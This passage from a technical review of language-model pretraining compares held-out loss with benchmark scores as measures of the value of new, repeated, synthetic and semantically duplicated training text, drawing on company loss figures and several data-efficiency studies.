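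The tests also differed, because Liu and colleagues retrained the models or added a classifier, while a benchmark usually scores a pretrained model's own answers. A more decisive experiment would compare a small model trained on more real text with a large one trained on less, both with the same loss, and test them before and after identical fine-tuning. If they scored equally before fine-tuning and the small model scored higher afterwards, the extra data would have had a benefit that doesn't show up in loss or ordinary benchmark scores.

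### OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures for many of their models, including several with nearly equal loss and very different abilities. Mowshowitz pointed out that loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

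Reasoning can improve a model's answers without affecting its loss. Loss measures how well the model predicts a fixed text, and the model must predict each token without first writing out any reasoning. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that such reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. A model can therefore get much better at mathematics by learning to use written reasoning well, even if its predictions of ordinary text stay the same.

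Kaplan replied to OpenAI with Anthropic's own loss curve. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, lists examples from the reply, with scores on a capability index that Anthropic calls AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
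| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so the Claude losses can't be compared with OpenAI's.

OpenAI's models rank differently by loss than by capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Their post-training differs a lot, since o1 and o3 are reasoning models and GPT-4.5 is not.

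GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 make a fairer comparison, because neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would be worth less than one point, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Almost all of that lead must come from something other than pretraining loss. Two models are too few to establish a reliable rate, and their post-training may also have differed, but the rate would have to be about 30 times higher for loss to explain o3's lead.

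Models with the same loss may still have been pretrained on different data. A developer might add text that makes a model easier to improve with reinforcement learning but hardly changes its loss on code. The published figures don't include the number of tokens or the kinds of text used to train each model, so they can't show whether this happened. Reinforcement learning and other post-training are the simpler explanation for most of the difference in performance, because they are known to have changed a great deal between GPT-4o and o3.

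Anthropic's newest figures show loss and capability improving together. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 with a much lower loss than its predecessors and a capability score well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) was likewise struck by how well OpenAI's loss figures still match perceived performance, even though loss does not measure success at tasks.

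### When loss and capability sped up

The timing also suggests that post-training caused much of the earlier progress. Cotra and Denain put the start of the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss in February 2026, but capabilities had begun improving faster well before that. In a later entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, nostalgebraist (2024) discussed this trend using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's best models in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, and doubled for Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether both changes were the same effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later.

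OpenAI's capability trend therefore changed more than a year before its loss trend did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, on three of four measures. The exception is based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on this kind of task. But several things changed within the same few months, including how much computation models used to answer, so the timing can't show how much of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning.

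We also can't tell how much of the rapid fall in loss during 2026 came from data. Under the additive scaling law, multiplying parameters and data by the same factors every year would make each year's drop in loss smaller than the last. OpenAI's drops got larger, so the company must have expanded its training runs faster than before, changed its methods or the kind of text it used, or some combination of these. At Anthropic, larger runs may not be the main cause. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs.

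The acceleration might also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz attributes this concern to Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. Ord also objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, while newer models train with more emphasis on code. Their loss could then fall faster on code than on prose, and models with equal loss on code might not be equally good at everything else. oaoage lists a related concern from Anthropic, that developers can change the loss figure by organising training or formatting the evaluation differently.

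### Open-weight models at the same perplexity

Researchers outside the big companies can run their own tests on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast these models improve when perplexity stays the same. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each one, he measured the log-perplexity of the base model, meaning the model before post-training, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted

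capability score = a + b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date of the finished model.

The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The constant c is how many points higher a model is expected to score than one released a year earlier whose base model had the same perplexity. Ivanov estimated c at 6.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so improvement at fixed perplexity was about 52 percent as fast (interval 35 to 75 percent).

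The equation fit well, explaining 90 percent of the variation in scores. But a developer who predicted scores from perplexity alone would still make large errors, because two models with equal perplexity released 18 months apart would differ by about 10 points on average.

Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The choice of text made little difference to the result, which weakens Ord's objection for these models. This is consistent with the evidence that the choice of held-out text can reverse a close comparison, because the 19 models differ enormously in size and strength. Their order is therefore less sensitive to the text than the order of two runs that differ by one batch of data. Perplexities on individual datasets also agreed less well than those on the three mixtures.

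The estimate changed more when Ivanov looked only at models from a single developer, though its margin of error still included 52 percent. All 19 models were reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the initial gain from learning to reason, such as the jump from GPT-4o to o1. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models. If it does, a cap on perplexity like the one OpenAI proposed could at most halve the pace of progress, since post-training would continue to improve models below the cap.

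The release date stands in for everything that changed over time and affected capability without lowering perplexity, so the 6.9 points can't be attributed to extra data alone. Better reinforcement learning is probably a large part of the effect, along with longer reasoning and perhaps training on material that resembles the benchmarks. If newer models also trained on more text, and that text improved them in ways that perplexity doesn't measure, the 6.9 points would include that benefit too. To isolate it, a researcher would need to add the number of training tokens to the equation and give every base model the same post-training.

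## Do loss and benchmarks put the same price on extra data?

Loss and benchmarks give roughly the same estimate of the value of extra data, as far as small experiments can show. A few studies report both loss and benchmark accuracy for models trained on the same limited text, so we can convert each measure into an equivalent number of tokens and compare the results. Accuracy often gives the higher figure, but the difference rarely exceeds the noise.

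Most of these studies start with a fixed amount of text and try to get more out of it by repeating it, averaging several models trained on it, or generating synthetic text from it. Because they test substitutes for new text, they give only indirect evidence about new text itself.

### Converting accuracy into tokens

The most complete comparison comes from Mandal and colleagues, who published reference curves for both loss and benchmark accuracy alongside their method, q0. The curves come from ordinary models in the nanochat family, trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average on three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy and SciQ, which cover science, and PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks.

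| Training tokens (millions) | Loss | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.732 | 38.64 |
| 200 | 3.883 | 51.67 |
| 400 | 3.367 | 59.27 |
| 600 | 3.200 | 62.01 |
| 800 | 3.126 | 63.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.046 | 64.32 |
| 1,200 | 3.003 | 64.29 |
| 1,400 | 2.967 | 65.70 |
| 1,600 | 2.947 | 65.99 |
| 1,800 | 2.913 | 66.59 |
| 2,000 | 2.892 | 67.55 |

To convert an accuracy Q into tokens, Mandal and colleagues find the two neighbouring rows with scores on either side of Q and draw a straight line between them:

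equivalent tokens = T₁ + (T₂ − T₁) × (Q − Q₁)/(Q₂ − Q₁).

The baseline scored 64.43 percent, which lies between the scores at 1,200 and 1,400 million tokens. Linear interpolation gives 1,200 + 200 × 0.14/1.41, or about 1,220 million. The baseline had 100 million tokens of text, so its accuracy multiplier is 12.2. The same procedure with loss gives a multiplier of 9.96.

The baseline trains eight models separately, for 32 epochs each, and averages their predictions. q0 uses the same total of 256 epochs but saves 128 snapshots from two long training runs. It trains most snapshots partly to imitate the previous one, then gives more weight to those that improve the combined prediction. A longer version uses 960 epochs.

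| Method | Multiplier by loss | Average accuracy (%) | Multiplier by accuracy | Accuracy multiplier if the score were 0.7 points lower or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.96 | 64.43 | 12.2 | 8.4 to 13.2 |
| q0 | 11.96 | 65.73 | 14.2 | 13.0 to 17.5 |
| q0, longer run | 12.87 | 66.00 | 16.0 | 13.4 to 18.2 |

Measured by accuracy, all three methods are worth about a fifth more data than when measured by loss, but the last column shows how uncertain that is. Each test has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.3 points, so the average of the three has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Part of this error cancels out because all the models answer the same questions, but the reference scores have errors too. Between 1,000 and 1,200 million tokens, the reference loss falls by 0.044, as in the Chinchilla example, while accuracy drops slightly. If the baseline had scored 64.30 percent instead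 of 64.43, its multiplier could have been anything from 9.9 to 12.0, because the accuracy curve passes through that score three times.

The loss multipliers are much steadier. When Mandal and colleagues repeated some runs, the loss changed by only about 0.001, which would change a multiplier by roughly 0.05.

The reference curves are also built differently. At each number of tokens, the loss curve uses the best of three model sizes, while the accuracy curve uses the average across runs. An average is lower than the best result, so a method needs less accuracy to match it and gets a higher multiplier. If the best models scored one point above the average throughout, the accuracy multipliers would be 7.8, 12.6 and 13.0. Most of the difference from the loss multipliers would then disappear for the two versions of q0, and the difference would reverse for the baseline.

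A fairer test compares the methods with one another, because a shared fault in the reference curve then partly cancels out. q0 is worth 1.20 times as much data as the baseline by loss and 1.16 times by accuracy. For the longer run, the ratios are 1.29 and 1.31. The two measures therefore agree closely on how much q0 improves on the baseline, and q0 itself shows no sign of a residual gain. The extra fifth could still be a real benefit of repeating text and averaging models, which the baseline also does, but the difference between the reference curves explains it at least as well.

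Results on the individual tests are less consistent. The baseline's data multiplier is 7.9 on ARC-Easy and 13.4 on SciQ. On PIQA, q0's multiplier falls from 17.0 to 14.7 in the longer run, even though the loss improves.

### Averaging models trained on 200 million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text if computing power were unlimited (*Pre-training under infinite compute*, 2025). Their standard recipe repeats the text and enlarges the model until the loss stops improving. They improved on it by using about 30 times the usual weight decay and averaging the outputs of several models. They then extrapolated the loss of this improved recipe to infinitely many, infinitely large models, and estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it.

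That figure has no accuracy equivalent, because nobody can run a benchmark on an infinite collection of models. Kim and colleagues recommend treating such extrapolations as rough estimates. The best ensemble they trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and a loss multiplier of 3.75. It outscored the best model trained with ordinary weight decay by just over 9 percent on PIQA, SciQ and ARC-Easy. They chose their recipes by loss before running these benchmarks, so the gain can't have come from tuning the recipes to the tests.

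Kim and colleagues did not publish a curve of accuracy against tokens, but Mandal and colleagues did for the same three tests, so we can use theirs for a rough conversion. On that curve, the ensemble's score of 64.39 percent corresponds to about 1,214 million tokens. If "9 percent" means percentage points, the ordinary model scored about 55.4 percent, which corresponds to 298 million tokens, and the accuracy multiplier is 4.1. If it means a relative gain, the ordinary model scored about 59.1 percent and the multiplier is 3.1. The loss multiplier of 3.75 lies between the two. The curve comes from different models and text, so it is too imprecise to distinguish multipliers this close, but the ensemble's gain seems to match about the same increase in data whether measured by accuracy or by loss.

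In the same experiments, Kim and colleagues trained a single model with 300 million parameters on the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. Its loss of 3.36 matched that of an ensemble of four models of the same size. The single model's accuracy was 62.19 percent and the four-model ensemble's was 62.45, a difference well within the standard error of about 0.7. This agrees with *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, in which accuracy plotted against loss follows a single curve.

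Extra passes over the text were an exception. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of epochs, overfitting began to lower benchmark scores only after about twice as many epochs as it took to raise loss. Stopping at the lowest loss would therefore have sacrificed some accuracy, as in the runs by Ni and colleagues.

### Four billion tokens against 73 billion

Kim and colleagues also report a much larger saving for an already pretrained model. They continued training Meta's open-weight Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical web text. The full collection has 73 billion tokens, but they limited their own method to 4 billion.

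| Training | Average on three mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.25 |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.59 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.48 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches, four epochs | 35.82 |
| Eight such models combined | 40.58 |
| 73 billion tokens, mostly original settings | 39.23 |

Kim and colleagues put the data saving at 17.5 times because the eight models scored higher than the model trained on the full collection. But they report no loss for these runs, so we can't tell whether the saving would be different if measured by loss.

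The 17.5-fold figure also includes the effect of better training settings. Smaller batches alone, without combining models, raised the score by 3.9 points. If each doubling of data raises accuracy by the same amount, about 2.1 points here, that gain equals the gain from training on 3.7 times as much data. The run on 73 billion tokens did not use the smaller batches, which might have improved it too. Most of the ensemble's lead comes from one test, GSM8K, where it scored 52.99 percent against 49.51. Its lead on the other two tests is at most half a point. The 17.5-fold figure does not appear in the abstract or main text of the conference version by Kim and colleagues.

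### Text written by another model

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, also led by Kim and Kotha, trains a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, plus synthetic text that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a larger model, wrote from the same pages. The simplest method rewrites each page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Two other methods build one long document, or "megadoc", from each page. One joins the rewrites to the original page, and the other inserts explanations into the page to supply missing background and reasoning.

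With 32 additions per page, rewriting lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41. Under the law that Kim and colleagues had fitted to the standard recipe, that drop is worth 1.48 times the data:

L(D) = 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23,

where D is in billions of tokens.

The paper reports accuracy gains on PIQA, SciQ and ARC-Easy as percentages, again without making clear whether they are percentage points or relative increases. The table shows conversions under both readings, based on Mandal and colleagues' curve. For the model trained only on web text, we assume a score of 58.5 percent, which a single model of that size achieved in Kim and colleagues' tests.

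| Synthetic text | Multiplier by loss | Reported accuracy gain (%) | Accuracy multiplier if the gain is relative | Accuracy multiplier if the gain is in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten pages | 1.48 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Rewritten pages joined together | 1.64 | 6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Pages with inserted explanations | 1.80 | 9 | 2.2 | 5.2 |

If the gains are relative, the two measures agree on both kinds of rewriting, and inserted explanations are worth somewhat more when measured by accuracy. If the gains are in percentage points, the extra data is worth more by accuracy in every case. The model trained with inserted explanations would then score 67.5 percent, three points above Kim and colleagues' best ensemble, even though its loss was probably about 0.06 worse.

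Inserted explanations could plausibly produce a real residual gain because they contain facts and reasoning steps that web pages leave out, which may help with science questions more than with predicting web text. The gain would then come from a new kind of text and from what the larger model had already learned, not from the amount of text. The researchers chose all training settings by loss on web text and noted that benchmark scores improved less smoothly than loss as they added more generated text.

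### Scores close to guessing

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tried to get more from repeated text by varying it on each pass. They replaced some tokens with random ones, or trained the model to predict text backwards or to predict a token further ahead. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of text. The best combination lowered the loss from 4.000 to 3.792.

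They state that a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponds to only one or two points of average accuracy. But their results for eight models don't support using this as an exchange rate:

| Training method | Loss | Average accuracy on five tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.000 | 41.0 |
| Backwards prediction | 3.910 | 42.5 |
| Random tokens (15%) and prediction further ahead | 3.909 | 41.2 |
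| Random tokens (15%) and backwards prediction | 3.884 | 41.2 |
| Prediction further ahead | 3.870 | 43.3 |
| Random tokens (15%) | 3.826 | 42.5 |
| Backwards prediction and prediction further ahead | 3.824 | 42.1 |
| All three, with random tokens at 5% | 3.792 | 42.9 |

In a straight-line fit to these results, accuracy rises by about 0.4 points for each 0.05 drop in loss. The scores scatter around that line by roughly one or two points. For example, two of the models have almost the same loss, 3.910 and 3.909, but their scores differ by 1.3 points.

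Guessing would score about 40 percent on these tests, so even the best model, at 43.3 percent, is only about three points above chance. Its average is 2.3 points higher than the ordinary model's, and 2.0 of those points come from COPA, a test of cause and effect on which it scored 60 percent and the ordinary model scored 50.

The choice of tests may also make loss and accuracy seem to agree more than they do. Chen, Zhang and colleagues started with ten tests and dropped five that could not distinguish the models. They kept the other five partly because the scores had a plausible order relative to loss. They treat accuracy only as supporting evidence, and warn that loss differences of 0.05 to 0.10 don't reliably change the score on any one test. The study also has no curve of accuracy against tokens, so it can't show whether these methods would look more or less valuable measured by accuracy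 than by loss.

### A larger comparison with new text

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, worked at a larger scale and included runs with real new text. They trained 3-billion-parameter models in three ways, using the same number of training steps. One model was trained on a limited collection repeated 20 times, and another on that collection plus synthetic text. The third, which they call the oracle, had access to up to 20 times as much distinct web text as the collection contained.

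Yang and colleagues made the synthetic text by finding pairs of related documents in the limited collection, training a model to write one document from the other, and using that model to generate new documents. They used no outside model, so the new text could not contain knowledge from elsewhere.

The oracle shows how much real new text would have helped, so we can calculate what share of that benefit the synthetic text provided. That share depends on the measure and the size of the run. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity on OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, and accuracy on six question-answering tests.

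| Length of run | Fall in perplexity: synthetic text / oracle | Share (%) | Rise in accuracy, in points: synthetic text / oracle | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion tokens | 0.53 / 1.02 | 52 | 2.32 / 5.54 | 42 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.02 / 0.12 | 17 | 0.84 / 1.73 | 49 |

Synthetic text provides a slightly smaller share of the oracle's gain when measured by accuracy than by perplexity in the shorter run, but nearly three times as large a share in the longer run. However, the oracle improves accuracy by only 1.73 points in the longer run, so an error of a quarter of a point would change the accuracy share by about 14 percentage points. The perplexity changes are so small that rounding alone could put the perplexity share anywhere from 12 to 22 percent. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) extends the comparison to a model with 6 billion parameters, where synthetic text provided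 58 percent of the oracle's gain in accuracy.

The oracle's results are the most direct evidence here about real new text. Compared with rereading the limited collection, it gained 5.4 points of accuracy for each unit drop in perplexity in the shorter run and 14.4 in the longer one. A developer who applied the first rate to the longer run would have predicted a gain of about 0.7 points, but the actual gain was 1.7. That doesn't establish a residual gain, because the same difference would appear if the curve relating accuracy to loss got steeper at lower losses.

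### How precise a test would have to be

Apart from Yang and colleagues' runs and the mathematics experiment, these models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and 200 million tokens of real text. The tests are also easy, mostly multiple-choice questions on school science and everyday common sense. Harder tests are of little use for models this small. All of Chen, Zhang and colleagues' models scored zero on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

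Easy tests could still detect a difference if they had enough questions. On Mandal and colleagues' reference curve, doubling the text from 1 to 2 billion tokens raises accuracy by 3.2 points, so 20 percent more text would add about 0.85 points. For that gap between two models to be twice its standard error, each model's average score would need a standard error of about 0.3 points instead of 0.7, which takes roughly five times as many questions. Researchers would also have to train each model several times, because more questions don't reduce the variation between training runs.

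## Do larger models need more new text than small-scale tests suggest?

Larger models need more new text than small-scale tests suggest if the small models train on the same pool of text as the large one will. Developers often judge data with small models because large training runs cost too much to repeat. A small model can go over the same text several times with little effect on its loss, which makes new text look unnecessary. A larger model benefits less from each repeat, so new text is worth more to it. Held-out loss reflects this difference when measured on the large model, so the undervaluing comes from testing on a small one.

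### The four-epoch rule

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2023) is the standard reference on repeated text. It covers more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some trained for as many as 1,500 epochs. In the largest comparison, models with 8.7 billion parameters were each trained on 178 billion tokens, counting repeats. A model that made four passes over 44 billion unique tokens had a final validation loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained on new text throughout. Benchmark scores also held up under moderate repetition. In models with 4.2 billion parameters, the average score on 19 language tasks did not change significantly up to about four epochs, and then it dropped.

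Muennighoff and colleagues summarised the value of repetition in a formula:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−(R − 1)/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and D′ is the amount of new text that would have the same effect as training on the unique tokens for R epochs. The estimated value of the constant R* is about 15. At that value, four epochs have the same effect as one epoch on 3.7 times as much unique text, and no number of epochs can match more than 16 times as much.

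The 0.5 percent increase in loss is larger than it seems, though later papers often cite this work as evidence that training for about four epochs does almost no harm. On the Chinchilla curve with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, an 8.7-billion-parameter model would have a loss 0.5 percent higher if it had trained on about 149 billion new tokens instead of 178 billion. By this rough conversion, which uses constants fitted to other text, repetition raised the loss as much as removing a sixth of the model's data would have.

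The formula also gives a repeated token the same value regardless of model size, although Muennighoff and colleagues separately discount parameters beyond the optimal number for the amount of unique text. It can't describe a run in which repetition raises the loss.

### What a second pass is worth

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, define the value of a repeated token as

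(U_eq − U)/(D − U),

where D is the total number of training tokens, repeats included, and U_eq is the effective data, the number of new tokens that would give the same loss in a single epoch.

In one example, a model with 59 million parameters reached 1.0308 bits per byte after two epochs over 25 billion tokens. A model of the same size reached 1.0296 after one epoch over 50 billion new tokens. On a curve fitted to single-epoch runs, a loss of 1.0308 corresponds to 46.2 billion new tokens. The second epoch was therefore worth 21.2 billion new tokens, or 0.85 of the 25 billion it repeated.

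The estimated value of the second epoch, relative to the same amount of new text, is very uncertain. Changing the measured loss by 0.002 can move it as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.12. At 0.63, replacing the second epoch with new text would have gained the equivalent of about 9 billion tokens. At 1.12, new text would have been worse than repeating the old text. The two runs differed in loss by only 0.0012, about the same as the 0.0011 difference between two independent runs on new text elsewhere in the study, with a model of this size.

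The estimated amount of data is so sensitive to small errors in loss because the curve of loss against data is nearly flat after this much training. In the Chinchilla formula, a small error δ in the loss changes the estimate by a fraction of about δ/(b × B/D^b). The data term B/D^b shrinks as D grows, so the same error in loss changes the estimate by a larger fraction. The table uses Besiroglu and colleagues' constants.

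| Training tokens | Data term B/D^b | Change in estimated data from a loss error of 0.005 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.197 | 7 |
| 1 trillion | 0.085 | 16 |
| 10 trillion | 0.037 | 37 |

So a developer who finds no measurable difference in loss between new and repeated text has not shown that the new text is worthless.

Chai and Xiong also trained a grid of models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on 5 to 300 tokens per parameter. Across the grid, a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of new text. Later epochs were worth less, and repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after four or five epochs with up to 20 tokens per parameter and after about ten with 300.

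*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reported the opposite trend, with repeats losing value as the number of tokens per parameter rises. Chai and Xiong point to a difference in method. They read the value of repeats off measured single-epoch curves, while the earlier work inferred it from a fitted law, an approach that magnifies small errors in the loss. The earlier models also used weight decay, and Chai and Xiong's did not.

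### The penalty grows with model size

The same grid gives a formula for how much loss a model gives up by repeating text instead of reading the same amount of new text:

penalty = 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) × N/U.

The penalty is in bits per byte, and N counts all the model's parameters. With the text and the number of epochs fixed, the penalty grows slightly faster than the model. For four epochs over 1 billion tokens, the penalty is about 0.003 for a model with 50 million parameters and 0.025 for one with 400 million. Chai and Xiong treat differences below 0.002 as unresolved, so a test on the smaller model would barely detect the penalty, even though it is nine times as large in the larger model.

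*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise finds that the penalty for repeating text grows faster than linearly with the ratio of model size to unique text. It attributes this penalty to overfitting. In its scaling law, repeated tokens keep lowering the data term, but they also add an overfitting penalty that grows with each pass.

In a separate experiment, Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same 1 billion tokens. The table shows how the loss in bits per byte changed for four of these models, relative to training for a single epoch. Negative numbers are improvements.

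| Parameters | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 million | −0.041 | −0.068 | −0.090 | −0.094 |
| 252 million | −0.048 | −0.077 | −0.076 | −0.056 |
| 1 billion | −0.063 | −0.091 | +0.019 | +0.191 |
| 2 billion | −0.065 | −0.090 | +0.120 | +0.496 |

The smallest of these models was still improving after 32 epochs. The largest did best at about 3.6 epochs, and training it for 16 gave a worse result than training it for one. A developer who tried 16 epochs on the 59-million-parameter model would conclude that 1 billion tokens were enough, and would then train the 2-billion-parameter model for far too many epochs.

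The difference is smaller at four epochs, but it still affects how much new text is worth. On average, each of the 3 billion repeated tokens was worth 0.81 of a new token in the 59-million-parameter model and 0.59 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Buying 3 billion new tokens instead would therefore add the equivalent of about 0.6 billion new tokens for the small model and 1.2 billion for the large one.

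These penalties are probably higher than a careful developer would see. Chai and Xiong used neither weight decay nor dropout, two common ways to limit overfitting, and Kim and colleagues gained much more from repeated text when they used strong weight decay. Chai and Xiong also measured only loss, so their results don't show how much benchmark accuracy the larger models would have lost.

### Shrinking the text along with the model

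A small test is much less misleading if the developer shrinks the pool of text in proportion to the model. When Chai and Xiong gave models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web pages stayed between 3.7 and 4.4. On code, it gradually fell from 3.1 to 2.5.

They also held the total at 20 tokens per parameter and took half of those tokens from text repeated eight times. On web pages, the penalty fell from 0.032 at 45 million parameters to 0.022 at 1.2 billion. A small-scale test that kept the same proportions would therefore slightly overstate a larger model's need for new text. The penalty formula also explains why four epochs looked almost harmless to Muennighoff and colleagues. Their largest models had about 20 training tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the formula gives a penalty of only about 0.01 bits per byte.

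A proportional test does not reduce the shortage, because a model ten times larger needs ten times as much unique text to keep the same ratio.

Developers can easily get the proportions wrong when they mix several kinds of text. Suppose the final run will use 1 trillion tokens, a tenth of them mathematics, and the developer has only 20 billion tokens of mathematics. The final model will train on that text five times. A pilot run with 10 billion tokens needs only 1 billion tokens of mathematics, so it never repeats any. The pilot therefore makes the existing collection look ample and more mathematics text look hardly worth buying.

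*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this as a reason experiments on data mixtures often fail to predict the best mixture at full scale. The remedy is to shrink each source before the pilot so that it repeats as often as it will in the final run. Here the pilot would make five passes over only 200 million tokens of mathematics. Matching repetition fixed the failed predictions across several model sizes and datasets.

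### Different documents with the same meaning

Counting epochs captures only exact repetition, but a corpus can also repeat the same content in different words, such as a news story from two agencies or an article and its translation. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi et al., 2026) argues that these semantic duplicates act more like exact copies as models become more capable.

Their first test compares gradients. A document's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters. If two documents have nearly the same gradient, training on the second adds little to training on the first. The researchers altered 1,000 educational web pages, for example by translating them into Chinese, French or German, dropping some words, or capitalising every other letter. They then measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of each original page and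 its altered version. This is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

In weaker models, a page's gradient was often as similar to that of an unrelated English page as to that of its own translation. Language and capitalization affected the gradient more than content did. In stronger models, a page's gradient was consistently closer to those of its altered versions than to those of unrelated pages. Within one family of models, this effect grew during training and appeared after fewer steps in larger models.

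In the second test, Kazdan and colleagues examined the text itself. They took 192 million web pages from an already deduplicated collection and used an embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million pages and found each page's nearest neighbour within the sample. Neighbours naturally get closer as a sample grows, and up to about a million pages they did so at a steady rate. Above 10 million, they were much closer than expected from that trend. In a collection of 44 million synthetic documents, this departure from the trend began at a sample size about a tenth as large.

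A pilot run could then be misleading both because its model is less capable and because its sample contains fewer near-duplicates. But texts with similar embeddings are not always redundant. Two pages about the same battle may have almost the same embedding and still contain different facts.

### Counting effective documents

Kazdan and colleagues combine the two effects in a formula for the number of documents' worth of independent training signal:

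n_eff = n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents the model trains on, and K is the effective pool, roughly the number of different meanings among them. The redundancy ρ is about equal to the average gradient similarity between two documents with the same meaning, so it should rise as models improve.

With 1 billion documents and an effective pool of 100 million meanings, each meaning comes up about ten times. The documents are then worth about 500 million independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and about 167 million if ρ is 0.5. The table also shows two ways of doubling the collection.

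| Documents | Effective pool | Independent documents if ρ = 0.1 | Independent documents if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 million | 500 million | 167 million |
| 2 billion | 100 million | 667 million | 182 million |
| 2 billion | 200 million | 1 billion | 333 million |

The second row adds only new versions of the old content, while the third adds the same number of documents with new content. When ρ is 0.1, the new content adds three times as much as the new versions, and when ρ is 0.5 it adds eleven times as much. If ρ were 0.1 for a small test model and 0.5 for a large one, the test would greatly understate the advantage of new content. Both values are illustrations, since the formula does not determine ρ for a model of a given size.

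Kazdan and colleagues then trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random, with repeats, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small pools barely hurt the small models. The larger models had higher losses than models trained on almost entirely new text, and the gap grew with model size, so a forecast from the small models would have been too optimistic. A formula with three fitted constants, based on training compute and pool size, predicted the losses to within 0.8 percent on average. It did almost as well when the researchers estimated the pool size from the similarity of neighbouring documents.

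The main limit of these runs is that they used exact copies in place of semantic duplicates. The researchers did not have the budget to train models large enough to treat a translation as a repeat, and they call exact copies a worst case. An exact copy has the same gradient as the original in a model of any size, so the runs show what happens when a pool is too small, but they can't show that a rising ρ does any harm. The larger models also trained on about ten times as many tokens as the smallest, and so went through each pool more often, which accounts for some of their higher penalty.

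Paraphrased pages lowered the loss in the experiments on stretching scarce data, which is some evidence that rewordings keep part of their value. But those models had well under a billion parameters, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison with models large enough that the gradients of a page and its paraphrase nearly coincide.

### A few documents repeated hundreds of times

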